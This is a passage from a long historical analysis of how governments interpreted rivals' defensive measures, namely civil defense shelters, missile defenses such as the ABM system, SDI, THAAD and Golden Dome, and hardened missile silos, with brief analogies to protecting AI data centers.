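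Some Americans wanted shelters because they would strengthen American nuclear threats, which might have worried Moscow. The strategist Herman Kahn argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that the United States could more credibly threaten nuclear war on behalf of its allies if it could protect its own people. Critics of Kennedy's shelter program accepted that protection and the willingness to risk war were connected, but they opposed building shelters for that reason. They feared that a public that expected to survive would tolerate policies that made war more likely.

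Soviet commentators publicly mocked the American program. A columnist for Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, wrote that "moles of bourgeois origin suffer from class blindness," according to Time's *Russia Shelters on the Other Side*. The article also reported that the Soviet government was spending an estimated $500 million a year on civil defense when the United States was spending $16.5 million. The column is therefore poor evidence of what Soviet leaders thought. They evidently didn't consider shelters useless, and if American shelters frightened them, they had little reason to admit it in a newspaper.

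Kennedy's civil defense program soon shrank. Congress approved the 1961 request but refused most of a much larger one the next year. Huntington's summary puts Kennedy's program at $550 million in 1979 dollars and President Richard Nixon's 1974 program at $115 million.

### The American argument over Soviet shelters

The Soviet program kept growing. Marshal Vasily Chuikov, who ran it, stressed the strategic role of civil defense in a secret 1965 article. American intelligence obtained it and circulated a translation, the CIA's *Civil Defense in a Missile/Nuclear War* (1976). Much else about the program was public, including Yegorov, Shlyakhov and Alabin's textbook *Civil Defense* (1970), which had a print run of 500,000.

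Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union at the University of Miami, studied this literature and argued in *War Survival in Soviet Strategy* (1976) that Soviet leaders considered civil defense essential to fighting and surviving a nuclear war. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the arms agreements of 1972, was more concerned with leverage. He warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976 that as Soviet civil defense improved, the United States could threaten fewer Soviet citizens, while Americans would remain exposed.

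In a 1977 *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War," the Harvard historian Richard Pipes made the bolder claim that Soviet generals saw shelters as part of a strategy that also included striking first and destroying the enemy's missiles. He reasoned that the Soviet Union had lost some 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, so a loss that would deter Americans might not deter Soviet leaders.

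*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, includes estimates by T. K. Jones of Boeing of Soviet deaths in an American attack. Jones estimated that if Soviet city dwellers walked for a day and then dug simple shelters, the attack would kill about 4 percent of the population. If they didn't dig, it would kill 27 percent, or roughly 70 million people. With a full evacuation and hasty shelters, the estimate fell to 2 percent.

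The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency disputed these estimates in December 1978. It calculated that the United States could still kill 70 to 85 million people after a perfect evacuation if it fired its reserve weapons at the evacuees and exploded them at ground level to spread fallout. Jones assumed that American planners would leave their targets unchanged, while the agency assumed that they would target the evacuees. The two estimates therefore depend more on American targeting than on the quality of Soviet shelters.

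Gouré and Pipes also relied heavily on what Soviet officers wrote. Officers in most countries plan to win, and anyone writing a civil defense manual has to tell readers that following it will help. The manuals are therefore weak evidence that Soviet leaders were ready to start a war, though the money spent on them shows that the leaders took survival seriously.

Officials in President Gerald Ford's administration were also divided. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Civil Defense Policy* (1976) contains the briefing book for a National Security Council meeting that December. Defense Department officials conceded that they could not confidently judge Soviet intent, but they thought that civil defense, combined with Soviet missiles, air defenses and missile defense research, suggested a strategy of limiting damage or winning a war. State Department officials saw civil defense as a hedge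 that would not make Soviet leaders much more willing to risk war. The group that prepared the study noted that the Soviet Union had agreed in 1972 to limit its missile defenses, which did not fit well with a strategy of winning a war.

In judging whether Soviet civil defense weakened American leverage, the Defense Department distinguished between shelters for the public and shelters for leaders. American war plans targeted the political, economic and military installations that the Soviet Union would need to recover, and did not measure success by civilian deaths. Protecting the public therefore did not interfere with the plans, but hardened factories and bunkers for leaders could. Officials expected that a much larger Soviet program might require more weapons, bigger ones or different targets.

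### What American intelligence found

The intelligence agencies finished a classified joint study of Soviet civil defense in December 1977, and an unclassified version, the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), came out the following summer. *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (Huntington, 1977) summarized a draft of about 350 pages for Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser.

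The analysts found enough blast shelters for about 110,000 Soviet leaders and 10 to 20 percent of the urban population, a share that could reach 15 to 30 percent by 1985. The program had about 117,000 full-time workers and cost about 400 million rubles a year. Duplicating it in the United States would have cost about $2 billion, while the existing American program cost less than $100 million. About three quarters of the $2 billion would have paid for personnel, so the comparison partly reflected American wages.

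The analysts also estimated what would happen if the United States fired 2,200 weapons at economic targets:

| Soviet time to prepare | Deaths | Total casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
| Over 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

Huntington predicted that both "the alarmists and the relaxers" would find support in the study, and the table shows why. With a week's preparation, deaths would fall well below Soviet losses in the Second World War, the comparison Pipes used. But Soviet leaders could get that result only by emptying their cities in view of American satellites, and Brown said the United States could put its forces on high alert within 48 hours. Soviet leaders therefore could not protect their population without giving up surprise.

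The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders probably believed civil defense would help their country survive but could have no confidence in how well it would work. Nothing could prevent massive industrial damage and economic breakdown. The shelters would therefore not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, and the analysts saw no reason to expect this to change in the foreseeable future.

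The public version describes a national program under military control that had sped up in the late 1960s but was "not a crash effort." It traces the program partly to a Soviet tradition of homeland defense, and it reports bureaucratic problems, public apathy and little protection for factories. One would not expect a government planning to start a war to prepare this way, although the program gave priority to leaders and essential workers, which fits a plan to keep fighting if war came.

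CIA officials worried about how Moscow would interpret the publication of these findings. The agency's January 1978 memo, *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense*, predicted that Soviet leaders would see publication as a move in the arms talks, perhaps an attempt to stake out a position before negotiations on civil defense, and would not believe that the agency simply wanted to inform the public.

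### Carter's answer and the Soviet response

In August 1978 senior officials met to decide what the United States should do. Brzezinski feared a crisis in which the Soviet government evacuated its cities in good order while Americans fled theirs in chaos, which would weaken the president's bargaining position. Brown did not expect Soviet civil defense to be effective but thought the option to evacuate American cities was worth $100 million. Spurgeon Keeny of the arms control agency insisted that the Soviet program was wholly ineffective, according to the minutes of the Policy Review Committee (1978).

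Most of the agencies involved favored crisis relocation, which meant moving people from likely targets to rural areas with food and fallout protection ready. Huntington's summary put the cost of an improved program at $1.6 billion over five years, compared with $700 million for the existing one. The improved program would shorten preparation from a year to a week or two and might save another 55 million Americans.

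Carter signed Presidential Directive 41 that September. It set out to "enhance deterrence and stability" together with American nuclear forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted those words when it reported plans to spend about $2 billion over five years. But Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the directive gave a rationale for civil defense without setting a budget. Congress never paid for the full program, and annual spending stayed near $100 million for the rest of Carter's term.

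American officials had also considered how Soviet leaders would view American shelters. The Ford briefing book recommended fallout shelters and evacuation plans at about $215 million a year. Defense officials argued that nobody could mistake such a program for part of a first-strike plan, because it was cheap and would take full effect only in a crisis. Blast shelters ready for immediate use would have cost $1.8 billion to $4.5 billion a year. The officials warned that these could be destabilizing if Soviet leaders linked them to a shift toward striking first, though they expected American missiles and bombers to matter more. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, told the 1978 meeting that an improved program would have only a mild effect on Soviet perceptions.

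Soviet media attacked Carter's program, as Pravda had mocked Kennedy's, while Soviet textbooks taught citizens how shelters and evacuation would protect them. The CIA memo had predicted that Soviet propaganda would try to stir up American opposition to civil defense. That aim gave Soviet spokesmen a reason to condemn civil defense whether or not it frightened them.

The two governments might have limited civil defense by agreement, but they did not. The White House's *US-Soviet Civil Defense Working Group* (1977) shows that American agencies prepared a paper on joint talks. At the 1978 meeting, Brzezinski proposed that both sides eliminate civil defense and air defense, and said a Soviet refusal would be a sure sign that Moscow was serious about its war-fighting doctrine. Brown disagreed. A refusal would have been poor evidence of Soviet intentions, because a Soviet government that feared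 attack, including from China, would also have refused to give up its shelters.

### What the KGB watched for

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began Operation RYaN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. It was a worldwide search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, describes a top secret telegram of February 1983 with instructions for the KGB's London station on reporting such signs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, later published the telegram.

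A longer list survives in East German files, as the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). KGB officers gave civil defense a section of its own, beside politics, military forces, intelligence services and the economy. They told agents to look for:

- emergency meetings of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), activity at its ten regional headquarters and a switch to wartime operations;
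- clearing out of shelters, tests of their ventilation and electricity, and new stocks of food and water;
- mass blood drives, relocation of blood banks to safer areas, extra hospital space and early discharge of patients;
- preparation of roads for evacuation, removal of military families and closure of the largest museums.

Nearly all of these are signs of preparation to use civil defense soon. The list mentions the installation of shelters and camouflaged accommodation, but the detailed signs under that heading concern shelters that already exist. Elsewhere, KGB officers mentioned an underground shelter in Netcong, New Jersey, intended for the telephone company AT&T. They already knew about the shelter and wanted reports of the company's headquarters staff moving in. They also listed extra physical protection at the most important industrial sites as a sign.

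Defense officials argued in 1976 that a program dependent on last-minute preparation would look harmless. It might have in peacetime, but in a crisis it would have produced many of the signs on the KGB's list within days. Permanent blast shelters would have looked more threatening during construction, but people could have used them later with less visible preparation. Similarly, a government that moved its AI servers into a bunker during a confrontation might cause more alarm than one that had kept them there for years.

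Many of the signs also had innocent explanations. FEMA handled natural disasters as well as civil defense, so a hurricane could set off emergency meetings and evacuations. Moscow asked its officers in London to find out the price paid to blood donors, although British donors gave blood for free. Gordievsky recalled that officers reported alarming information because Moscow had asked for it, even though they did not believe it.

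RYaN shows that Soviet intelligence took the possibility of a surprise attack seriously enough to look for signs of one, but not that American shelters had created that fear. In the 1984 list, KGB officers used civil defense as one of hundreds of clues to when an attack might come.

### Why Swiss shelters alarmed no one

Switzerland built far more shelter space for its size than either superpower. Laws passed in 1963 required shelters in new buildings, and by 2006 the country had about 8.6 million places for some 7.5 million people. No neighboring government appears to have treated this as preparation for war.

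Switzerland had no nuclear weapons and belonged to no alliance. No other government relied on threatening Swiss cities to deter a Swiss attack, so the shelters did not weaken any country's deterrent. The shelters also had an obvious defensive explanation, since fallout from a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would have drifted over Switzerland whether or not it took part.

The Swiss shelters caused less alarm than the Soviet ones, probably mainly because the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and Switzerland had none. The Swiss also built slowly and in the open, but the Soviet program grew gradually too, with widely published manuals, and it still alarmed Americans. Swiss officials did study building nuclear weapons, and the last of that work ended only in 1988. If they had built an arsenal, other governments might have seen the same shelters quite differently.

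West Germany, which also had no nuclear weapons of its own, offers some support. Huntington mentioned in 1978 that the Germans were trying to include shelters in new construction. He worried that by 2000 the United States might be the only major country without shelters for much of its urban population, and he did not treat the German effort as a threat.

### Which readings changed policy

The people most confident that shelters revealed a Soviet plan to win a nuclear war were outside the government. Nitze and Pipes belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for a larger military and against Carter's arms treaty. But in 1976 the CIA had invited Pipes to lead Team B, a panel of outside experts that challenged its estimates of Soviet strategy. Most Defense Department officials held a milder version of the suspicion. In their joint study, the intelligence agencies rejected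 the prediction that shelters would make Soviet leaders bolder.

Nitze, Pipes and Jones joined President Ronald Reagan's administration, which proposed a $4.2 billion civil defense program in 1982. Congress provided only a fraction of the money, many local governments refused to plan for relocation, and federal officials dropped the idea in the mid-1980s. The alarm led to directives and budget requests, but the United States never built a shelter system comparable to the Soviet one.

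Soviet bunkers for leaders had a clearer effect on American war plans. In July 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership and its means of command. The bunkers were not the only reason for the directive, but planners who wanted to threaten Soviet leaders had to be able to reach them underground, regardless of why the Soviet government had built the bunkers.

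## How missile defense was read, from the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

Missile defense interferes more directly with a rival's ability to retaliate than shelters do, because it tries to shoot down warheads rather than protect people from the ones that arrive. Moscow and Beijing have protested loudly against American missile defenses since the 1980s. They have changed their own forces less often, and when they have, they have mostly looked for ways to get past the defenses rather than copy them.

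### Why a partial shield can look worse than a full one

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described the American side of this as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after a surprise attack. He estimated that 400 American weapons of about a megaton each could destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

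This kind of deterrence depends on how many warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, and its rival could destroy all but 60 of them in a surprise attack. The table shows how many would get through if the rival's interceptors never missed.

| | No defense | Defense that stops 50 | Defense that stops 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The country attacks first with 1,000** | 1,000 | 950 | 0 |
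| **The country retaliates with the surviving 60** | 60 | 10 | 0 |

The small defense stops 50 warheads in both rows, but it saves far more people in the second. An attack with 1,000 warheads would hit large cities several times over, so stopping 50 would make little difference. If only 60 were coming, stopping 50 could save most of the cities. The defense is therefore nearly useless to a rival that waits to be attacked and very valuable to one that attacks first. The country might reasonably suspect that its rival had bought the defense for use with a first strike.

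A defense that stopped all 1,000 warheads would take away more of the country's leverage, since the country could no longer retaliate at all. But the rival would be equally safe from those warheads whether it struck first or waited, so buying the defense would be weaker evidence of which it planned to do. Nobody has built such a defense against a large arsenal, and the arguments since the 1960s have been about partial ones.

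For 60 warheads to arrive again, 110 must survive the first strike instead of 60. If the survival rate stays at 6 percent, the country needs more than 800 additional warheads. It could instead keep its 1,000 warheads and put more of them on submarines, so that 11 percent survive, or add decoys that use up the interceptors. Fifty interceptors could therefore lead the country to build hundreds of warheads or none, depending on which remedy it finds cheapest.

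A country cannot count on its rival's missile defense failing, even though interceptors miss and a rival planning a first strike could not test the defense against real retaliation beforehand.

### McNamara against the Joint Chiefs

American officials faced a similar problem in December 1966. The Soviet Union was putting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) around Moscow, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to spend $10 billion on an American system to protect 25 cities. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) records McNamara's argument against the plan to President Lyndon Johnson.

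McNamara said that if the United States built the system and the Soviet Union did not respond, a war that the United States started would kill 70 million Soviet citizens but only 15 million Americans. Soviet planners would want to raise American deaths back to about 80 million, so they would add missiles. The United States would then have to expand its defense. He expected each side to spend $30 billion to $40 billion over two decades and end up no better off. When Johnson asked what would happen if the Soviet Union did not react, McNamara called that "inconceivable."

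General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet response. He added that any response would cost the Soviets money and that the defense might save 30 million to 50 million American lives. The Chiefs also thought that building it would show that the United States was not planning a first strike. But their list of its advantages included preserving the favorable balance of power that had helped during the Cuban missile crisis, and Soviet officials would probably have paid more attention to that than to any reassurance about a first strike.

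At the meeting, McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, said the United States had gone ahead with Poseidon, a new submarine-launched missile, and other measures to make sure it could get through Soviet defenses. McNamara considered those defenses almost worthless and said the United States had overreacted to them. The Soviet system had therefore changed American forces even though McNamara did not think it would save any Soviet lives.

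### Kosygin's defense of defense

Soviet leaders at first found the American objection to missile defense hard to take seriously. In London in February 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin called it "obscurantism and misanthropy" to prefer offensive weapons because they were cheaper. He argued that a country that built defenses without adding offensive weapons was plainly concerned with defense. But he also said he understood that defenses on one side stimulated new offensive weapons on the other, according to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967).

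Johnson and McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin in June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin told them that offensive weapons, not ABMs, were the main cause of tension, and that McNamara's remarks about cost still shocked him, according to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Two days later he rejected talks that covered only defensive systems. Johnson answered that he wanted to discuss both kinds of weapon. Kosygin still saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

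Kosygin may well have believed that defenses were harmless, but he also had a practical reason to say so. The United States was ahead in offensive weapons but, as he had pointed out in London, was doing less work on missile defense than the Soviet Union. A freeze on defenses alone would have stopped the part of the competition where the Soviet Union led.

### The action-reaction speech and the ABM Treaty

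In September 1967 McNamara made his argument publicly in San Francisco. He said that a buildup of offensive or defensive weapons on either side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side," whatever either side intended, and he called this the action-reaction phenomenon. The argument is about loss of leverage, since a government that wants to be able to retaliate has to respond to a defense even if it trusts the people who built it. McNamara applied the same reasoning to the United States, saying it did not really matter whether Soviet leaders wanted a first-strike capability, because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate regardless.

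In the same speech, McNamara endorsed a limited missile defense, supposedly against China, as Michael Krepon points out in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* had said that such a system could keep American deaths in a Chinese attack below two million if China had 75 missiles, and possibly at zero if it had no more than 25. As a by-product, the system would reduce American deaths in a Soviet attack, at least until the Soviet Union responded. Soviet planners therefore had a reason to care about a defense that was officially directed at China.

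In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress that limiting defenses would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons, according to the National Security Archive. If neither country could protect itself, neither would need more missiles to overwhelm the other's defenses. Some writers on AI now treat the treaty as a model for leaving data centers exposed.

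The treaty limited missile defense without abolishing it. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* summarizes the terms. Each country could have:

- one defended area around its capital and another around a field of intercontinental missiles, at least 1,300 kilometers apart;
- up to 100 interceptors and 100 launchers in each area;
- new early-warning radars, if it built them on its borders and pointed them outward.

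The ABM Treaty banned a nationwide missile defense or a base for one. It also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload quickly, and upgrades that would let antiaircraft missiles shoot down long-range ballistic missiles. Its limits on radars mattered because large radars take years to build. A country secretly planning a nationwide defense would have had to start building them in the interior, where satellites could see them.

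A protocol signed in 1974 limited each side to one missile defense area. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States chose to defend missiles near Grand Forks, North Dakota, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. The American choice was less threatening in principle because it protected missiles rather than people. The United States shut the site down in 1976.

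Soviet leaders may have signed the ABM Treaty because they had accepted McNamara's reasoning. They also got an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, which met Kosygin's demand that the two sides discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. Time's *The ABM* reported that by the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union led in deployment but not in technology. If Soviet leaders expected to fall behind in missile defense, they had good reason to limit it, whether or not they thought defenses were destabilizing.

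### Wohlstetter's objection

Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, attacked the action-reaction theory in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, calling it a "portentous tautology." He accepted that rivals pay attention to each other's weapons, but he did not think this meant that each American program caused a Soviet one. He also thought that the two governments had real conflicts of interest, and that their arms decisions were not just failures to notice the interests they shared.

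Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) add evidence for Wohlstetter's argument in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. Wohlstetter had found that American forecasts tended to underestimate Soviet forces, although supporters of the action-reaction theory accused American planners of assuming the worst. American defense spending fell by 38 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1978, while Soviet nuclear forces grew rapidly. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Congress in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

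Trachtenberg and his coauthors support missile defense, and they mostly interviewed former American officials, several of whom had worked on the disputed programs. But some of their examples are hard to explain with the theory. American air defenses in the 1950s and early 1960s may have led Soviet planners to put less emphasis on bombers, in which case a defense discouraged the weapon it was meant to stop. And in the decade after the ABM Treaty removed the threat of nationwide defenses, both countries added thousands of warheads, despite Kissinger's prediction about incentives.

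Wohlstetter's evidence is strongest against the claim that American programs determined the overall size of the Soviet arsenal. It is much weaker evidence that missile defenses had no effect, because a country can respond to a defense without building more missiles, by putting several warheads or some decoys on each missile it already has. Vance's account of Poseidon is an example, and he was an official explaining his own government's decision rather than inferring Moscow's.

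### Star Wars and the Soviet archives

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars. Reagan hoped that lasers and other new weapons, some of them in space, would one day make nuclear missiles obsolete. Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to stop them from retaliating after an American first strike.

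American intelligence analysts applied this partial-shield argument to the Soviet Union in the same period. They judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their missile defenses against a full American attack, but would value them against American retaliation already weakened by a Soviet first strike. The United States was also modernizing its nuclear missiles and preparing to put new ones in Europe, close to Soviet targets. From Moscow, American missile defense looked like part of a coordinated effort to change the balance.

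The best evidence of how the Soviet government then responded comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defense industry. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to show that the response was a large program with few new projects.

In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two groups of research programs on missile defense and space weapons. They were supposed to create the technology for a multilayered defense by 1995, in case the country decided to deploy one. But most of the main projects were older than SDI. Engineers had started work on Skif, a laser for attacking satellites, in 1976, and the government had approved new defenses for Moscow in 1978. The industry also included the Mir space station in the programs, probably because projects labeled as answers to SDI were more likely to get funding.

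Soviet defense contractors were happier about the Strategic Defense Initiative than Soviet diplomats were. The contractors asked for a Soviet version of the program, although a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had advised that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. When a rival government feels threatened by a protective measure, some people within it may find the threat useful.

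The Soviet response changed after the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where the Soviets offered deep cuts in offensive weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later, the Soviet leadership asked for cheaper ways to defeat a missile defense. Engineers proposed missiles that would finish their powered flight sooner, giving space weapons less time to hit them. Another design had up to ten separate second stages, which would have given the defense several targets instead of one. Officials approved these plans in 1987 but did not carry out the missile countermeasures, which they meant to use only if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

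The arms talks had a large effect on Skif. Soviet leaders ordered an early test flight in 1985, but by early 1987 the spacecraft had become an embarrassment for their negotiators, and officials canceled every experiment on board that resembled a weapons test. It launched in May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit, and work on its successor stopped by September.

Only three of the anti-SDI projects reached flight tests by 1990. Two were ground-based anti-satellite weapons, and the third was Albatros, a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid missile defenses. Podvig concludes that SDI made arms control negotiations harder and strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted to continue the arms race. He also concludes that, contrary to the claims of some of Reagan's admirers, it put no measurable strain on the Soviet economy and did not push Moscow into arms control.

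These findings are strong evidence that SDI provoked more Soviet protest than Soviet hardware, but they cannot show what would have happened if the United States had built it. Podvig thinks that without the arms talks, the two countries would have entered a new round of the arms race even if the American technology had disappointed its supporters.

### Defenses aimed at someone else

A missile defense can worry a government whose missiles it was not built to stop. Such governments have often reacted more strongly than the official target, usually because they have fewer warheads.

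Moscow's ABM system is an early example, and probably the clearest case here of a defense changing another country's forces. Its hundred interceptors could do little against thousands of American warheads. But Britain normally had only one missile submarine certain to be at sea, with 16 missiles and 48 warheads, which put it close to the position of the country with 60 survivors. British governments spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a secret project to add decoys and harden the warheads so that they could still reach Moscow. It entered service in 1982.

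In July 2016 the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system (THAAD) against North Korean missiles. North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb that January and was launching missiles frequently, so the stated purpose was easy to believe, but China still protested. THAAD interceptors have a range of only about 200 kilometers and could not hit Chinese missiles on their way to the United States. Chinese officials objected mainly to the radar, which they said had a range extending far into China.

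China then had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the continental United States, and the United States was increasing its long-range interceptors in Alaska and California from 30 to 44. Chinese specialists feared that the THAAD radar in South Korea could track Chinese missile tests from an unusual angle, help the Americans learn to tell warheads from decoys, and in a war might pass that information to the interceptors in Alaska. Chinese officials also saw THAAD as a step toward a regional defense network linking the United States, Japan and South Korea.

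American and South Korean officials replied that they would run the radar in a mode meant for guiding THAAD's interceptors, with a range of several hundred kilometers. The United States already had two radars of the same type in Japan, so one more would add little. But operators could switch the radar to its longer-range mode within hours, and Chinese officials could not have checked from outside which mode it was in. Washington offered to explain the technical details, but Beijing was not interested. A briefing might have corrected a misunderstanding about the radar, but the radar would still have had its longer-range mode.

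China did change its behavior toward South Korea. Chinese authorities closed dozens of stores belonging to Lotte, the company that had supplied the land for the THAAD battery, and stopped group tours. The number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell from about 8 million in 2016 to about 4 million in 2017. South Korea kept the battery, but in October 2017 its government said it was not considering more, would not join an American missile defense network and would not turn its cooperation with Japan and the United States into a military alliance.

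It is much harder to find a change in Chinese nuclear forces that THAAD caused. China was already putting several warheads on some of its missiles and building missile submarines, and it had reasons for both that were unrelated to the THAAD radar. The economic punishment is still a useful precedent for the Emirates, because a host country that accepts American equipment as protection against a nearby enemy may be the one punished when a larger power objects.

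### Golden Dome

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, partly to build a national missile defense. For two decades American officials told China and Russia that this defense was meant to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea. On January 27, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a much broader defense, later named Golden Dome, against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries." Under the order, the system would include interceptors in space and would also help guarantee the American ability to retaliate.

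In May 2025 Trump said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion, be operating by the end of his term and stop close to 100 percent of missiles. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system meant to stop only one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. If the budget office's estimate is closer, Golden Dome will be another partial shield, and its effect will again depend on how many Chinese or Russian warheads would survive a first strike.

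China and Russia had already condemned the plan in a joint statement on May 8, calling it deeply destabilizing and accusing the United States of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Later that month the Chinese foreign ministry warned that Golden Dome could turn space into a battlefield. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder, calling the plan a sovereign matter for the United States. In September President Putin offered to keep observing the limits in New START, the last treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, for a year after it expired. He added that American interceptors in space could undo this restraint and that Russia would respond.

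New START expired in February 2026. That month, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and committed to "maintaining strategic stability and international security," according to China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Russian and Chinese officials have long used the phrase "strategic stability" when objecting to missile defense, but it is vague enough for an American president to sign. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the three countries plan to discuss lowering nuclear risks.

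The large changes in Chinese and Russian forces started before Golden Dome was announced in 2025, so the program cannot have caused them. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Fear of American missile defenses in general may have contributed to this growth, along with fear of American conventional weapons and a wish for greater standing.

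Avangard, one of Russia's newest weapons for getting past missile defenses, descends from the Albatros glider, a design that Soviet engineers had kept alive since the 1980s. As Podvig notes, Russia tested Albatros again in 2004 and presented it as part of its response to American missile defense. Avangard entered service in 2019, after Putin had described it and several other weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In this case Russia did match its protest with a change in its forces, though the underlying design predated the withdrawal.

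Golden Dome has so far drawn protests and a conditional threat, but no new buildup that can be traced to it. This is only weak reassurance, because anything Chinese or Russian leaders decided in 2025 to build in response might not be visible yet. In 1987, Soviet planners did not expect to fit their countermeasures into deployed missiles until the mid-1990s, when the next generation of missiles was due.

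## How hardened missile silos and buried enrichment plants were read

Hardening a data center is closer to putting a weapon or a factory in a bunker than to protecting a country's people with shelters and missile defenses. American strategists came to think that hardened silos for nuclear missiles made war less likely, even when the missiles were Soviet. But American officials treated an underground uranium enrichment plant in Iran as part of a plan to build a bomb, and American aircraft attacked it in 2025.

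### Why strategists came to favor silos and submarines

In the early 1950s, American nuclear forces consisted mainly of bombers parked in the open at Strategic Air Command bases. RAND's 1954 paper *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* says that if Soviet missiles could destroy these bombers on the ground, the American promise to retaliate would be "fictitious," and the United States could do the Soviet Union serious harm only by attacking first. The RAND analysts expected this to make the United States "rather trigger happy."

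Albert Wohlstetter, who later attacked McNamara's action-reaction theory, developed the argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his main point was that deterrence depends on second-strike capability rather than the total number of weapons.

A country could make sure in several ways that enough of its weapons survived an attack. RAND's 1959 *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* proposed faster production of hardened Atlas missiles, and discussed moving missiles on land and extending the use of Polaris submarines. Unlike submarines, which survive because the enemy cannot find them, silos are easy to find but hard to destroy. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, notes that an attacker who can destroy a missile on the surface may be unable to do so once it is in a hardened silo.

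Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an even chance of destroying the missile inside. If one country fires all its missiles at the other's silos, it destroys about 50 and has none left, while the other country still has about 50, so the attacker would have been better off not attacking. That is why some American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to harden its missiles too.

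Protecting missiles was also cheaper than protecting people. In the 1960s the Air Force general Glenn Kent studied every kind of program for limiting the damage from a Soviet attack, including shelters and missile defenses. Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* says the study concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of these programs with a larger attack that cost less than the program itself. American policy then put more emphasis on second-strike capability.

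### When a silo protects a first strike

If each of the 100 missiles carries ten warheads, an attacker can aim one warhead at every enemy silo by firing only ten missiles. The attacker again destroys about 50 silos, but now has 900 warheads left to the victim's 500. The silos are as strong as before, yet attacking first has become worthwhile, at least on paper. If better accuracy raised the chance of destroying a silo to 90 percent, the victim would have only 100 warheads left.

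Some Americans feared an attack like this in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Soviet Union had 308 heavy SS-18 missiles in very hard silos. Each could carry ten warheads, enough in total for almost three per American missile silo. Paul Nitze and others who thought Soviet shelters were meant for fighting a war saw these missiles as part of the same preparations. But American submarines and some of the silos would have survived the attack. Soviet planners also had reason to worry about the American Minuteman III, which carried three accurate warheads and sat in a hardened silo too.

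Strategists noticed early that protection could serve more than one purpose. The RAND paper of 1959 also recommended hardening the communications and data processing of American defenses so the country could fight a war and limit the damage. Wohlstetter cautioned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that a force able to blunt a badly planned enemy attack might suggest an intention to strike first, unless its owner also had a very strong second-strike capability.

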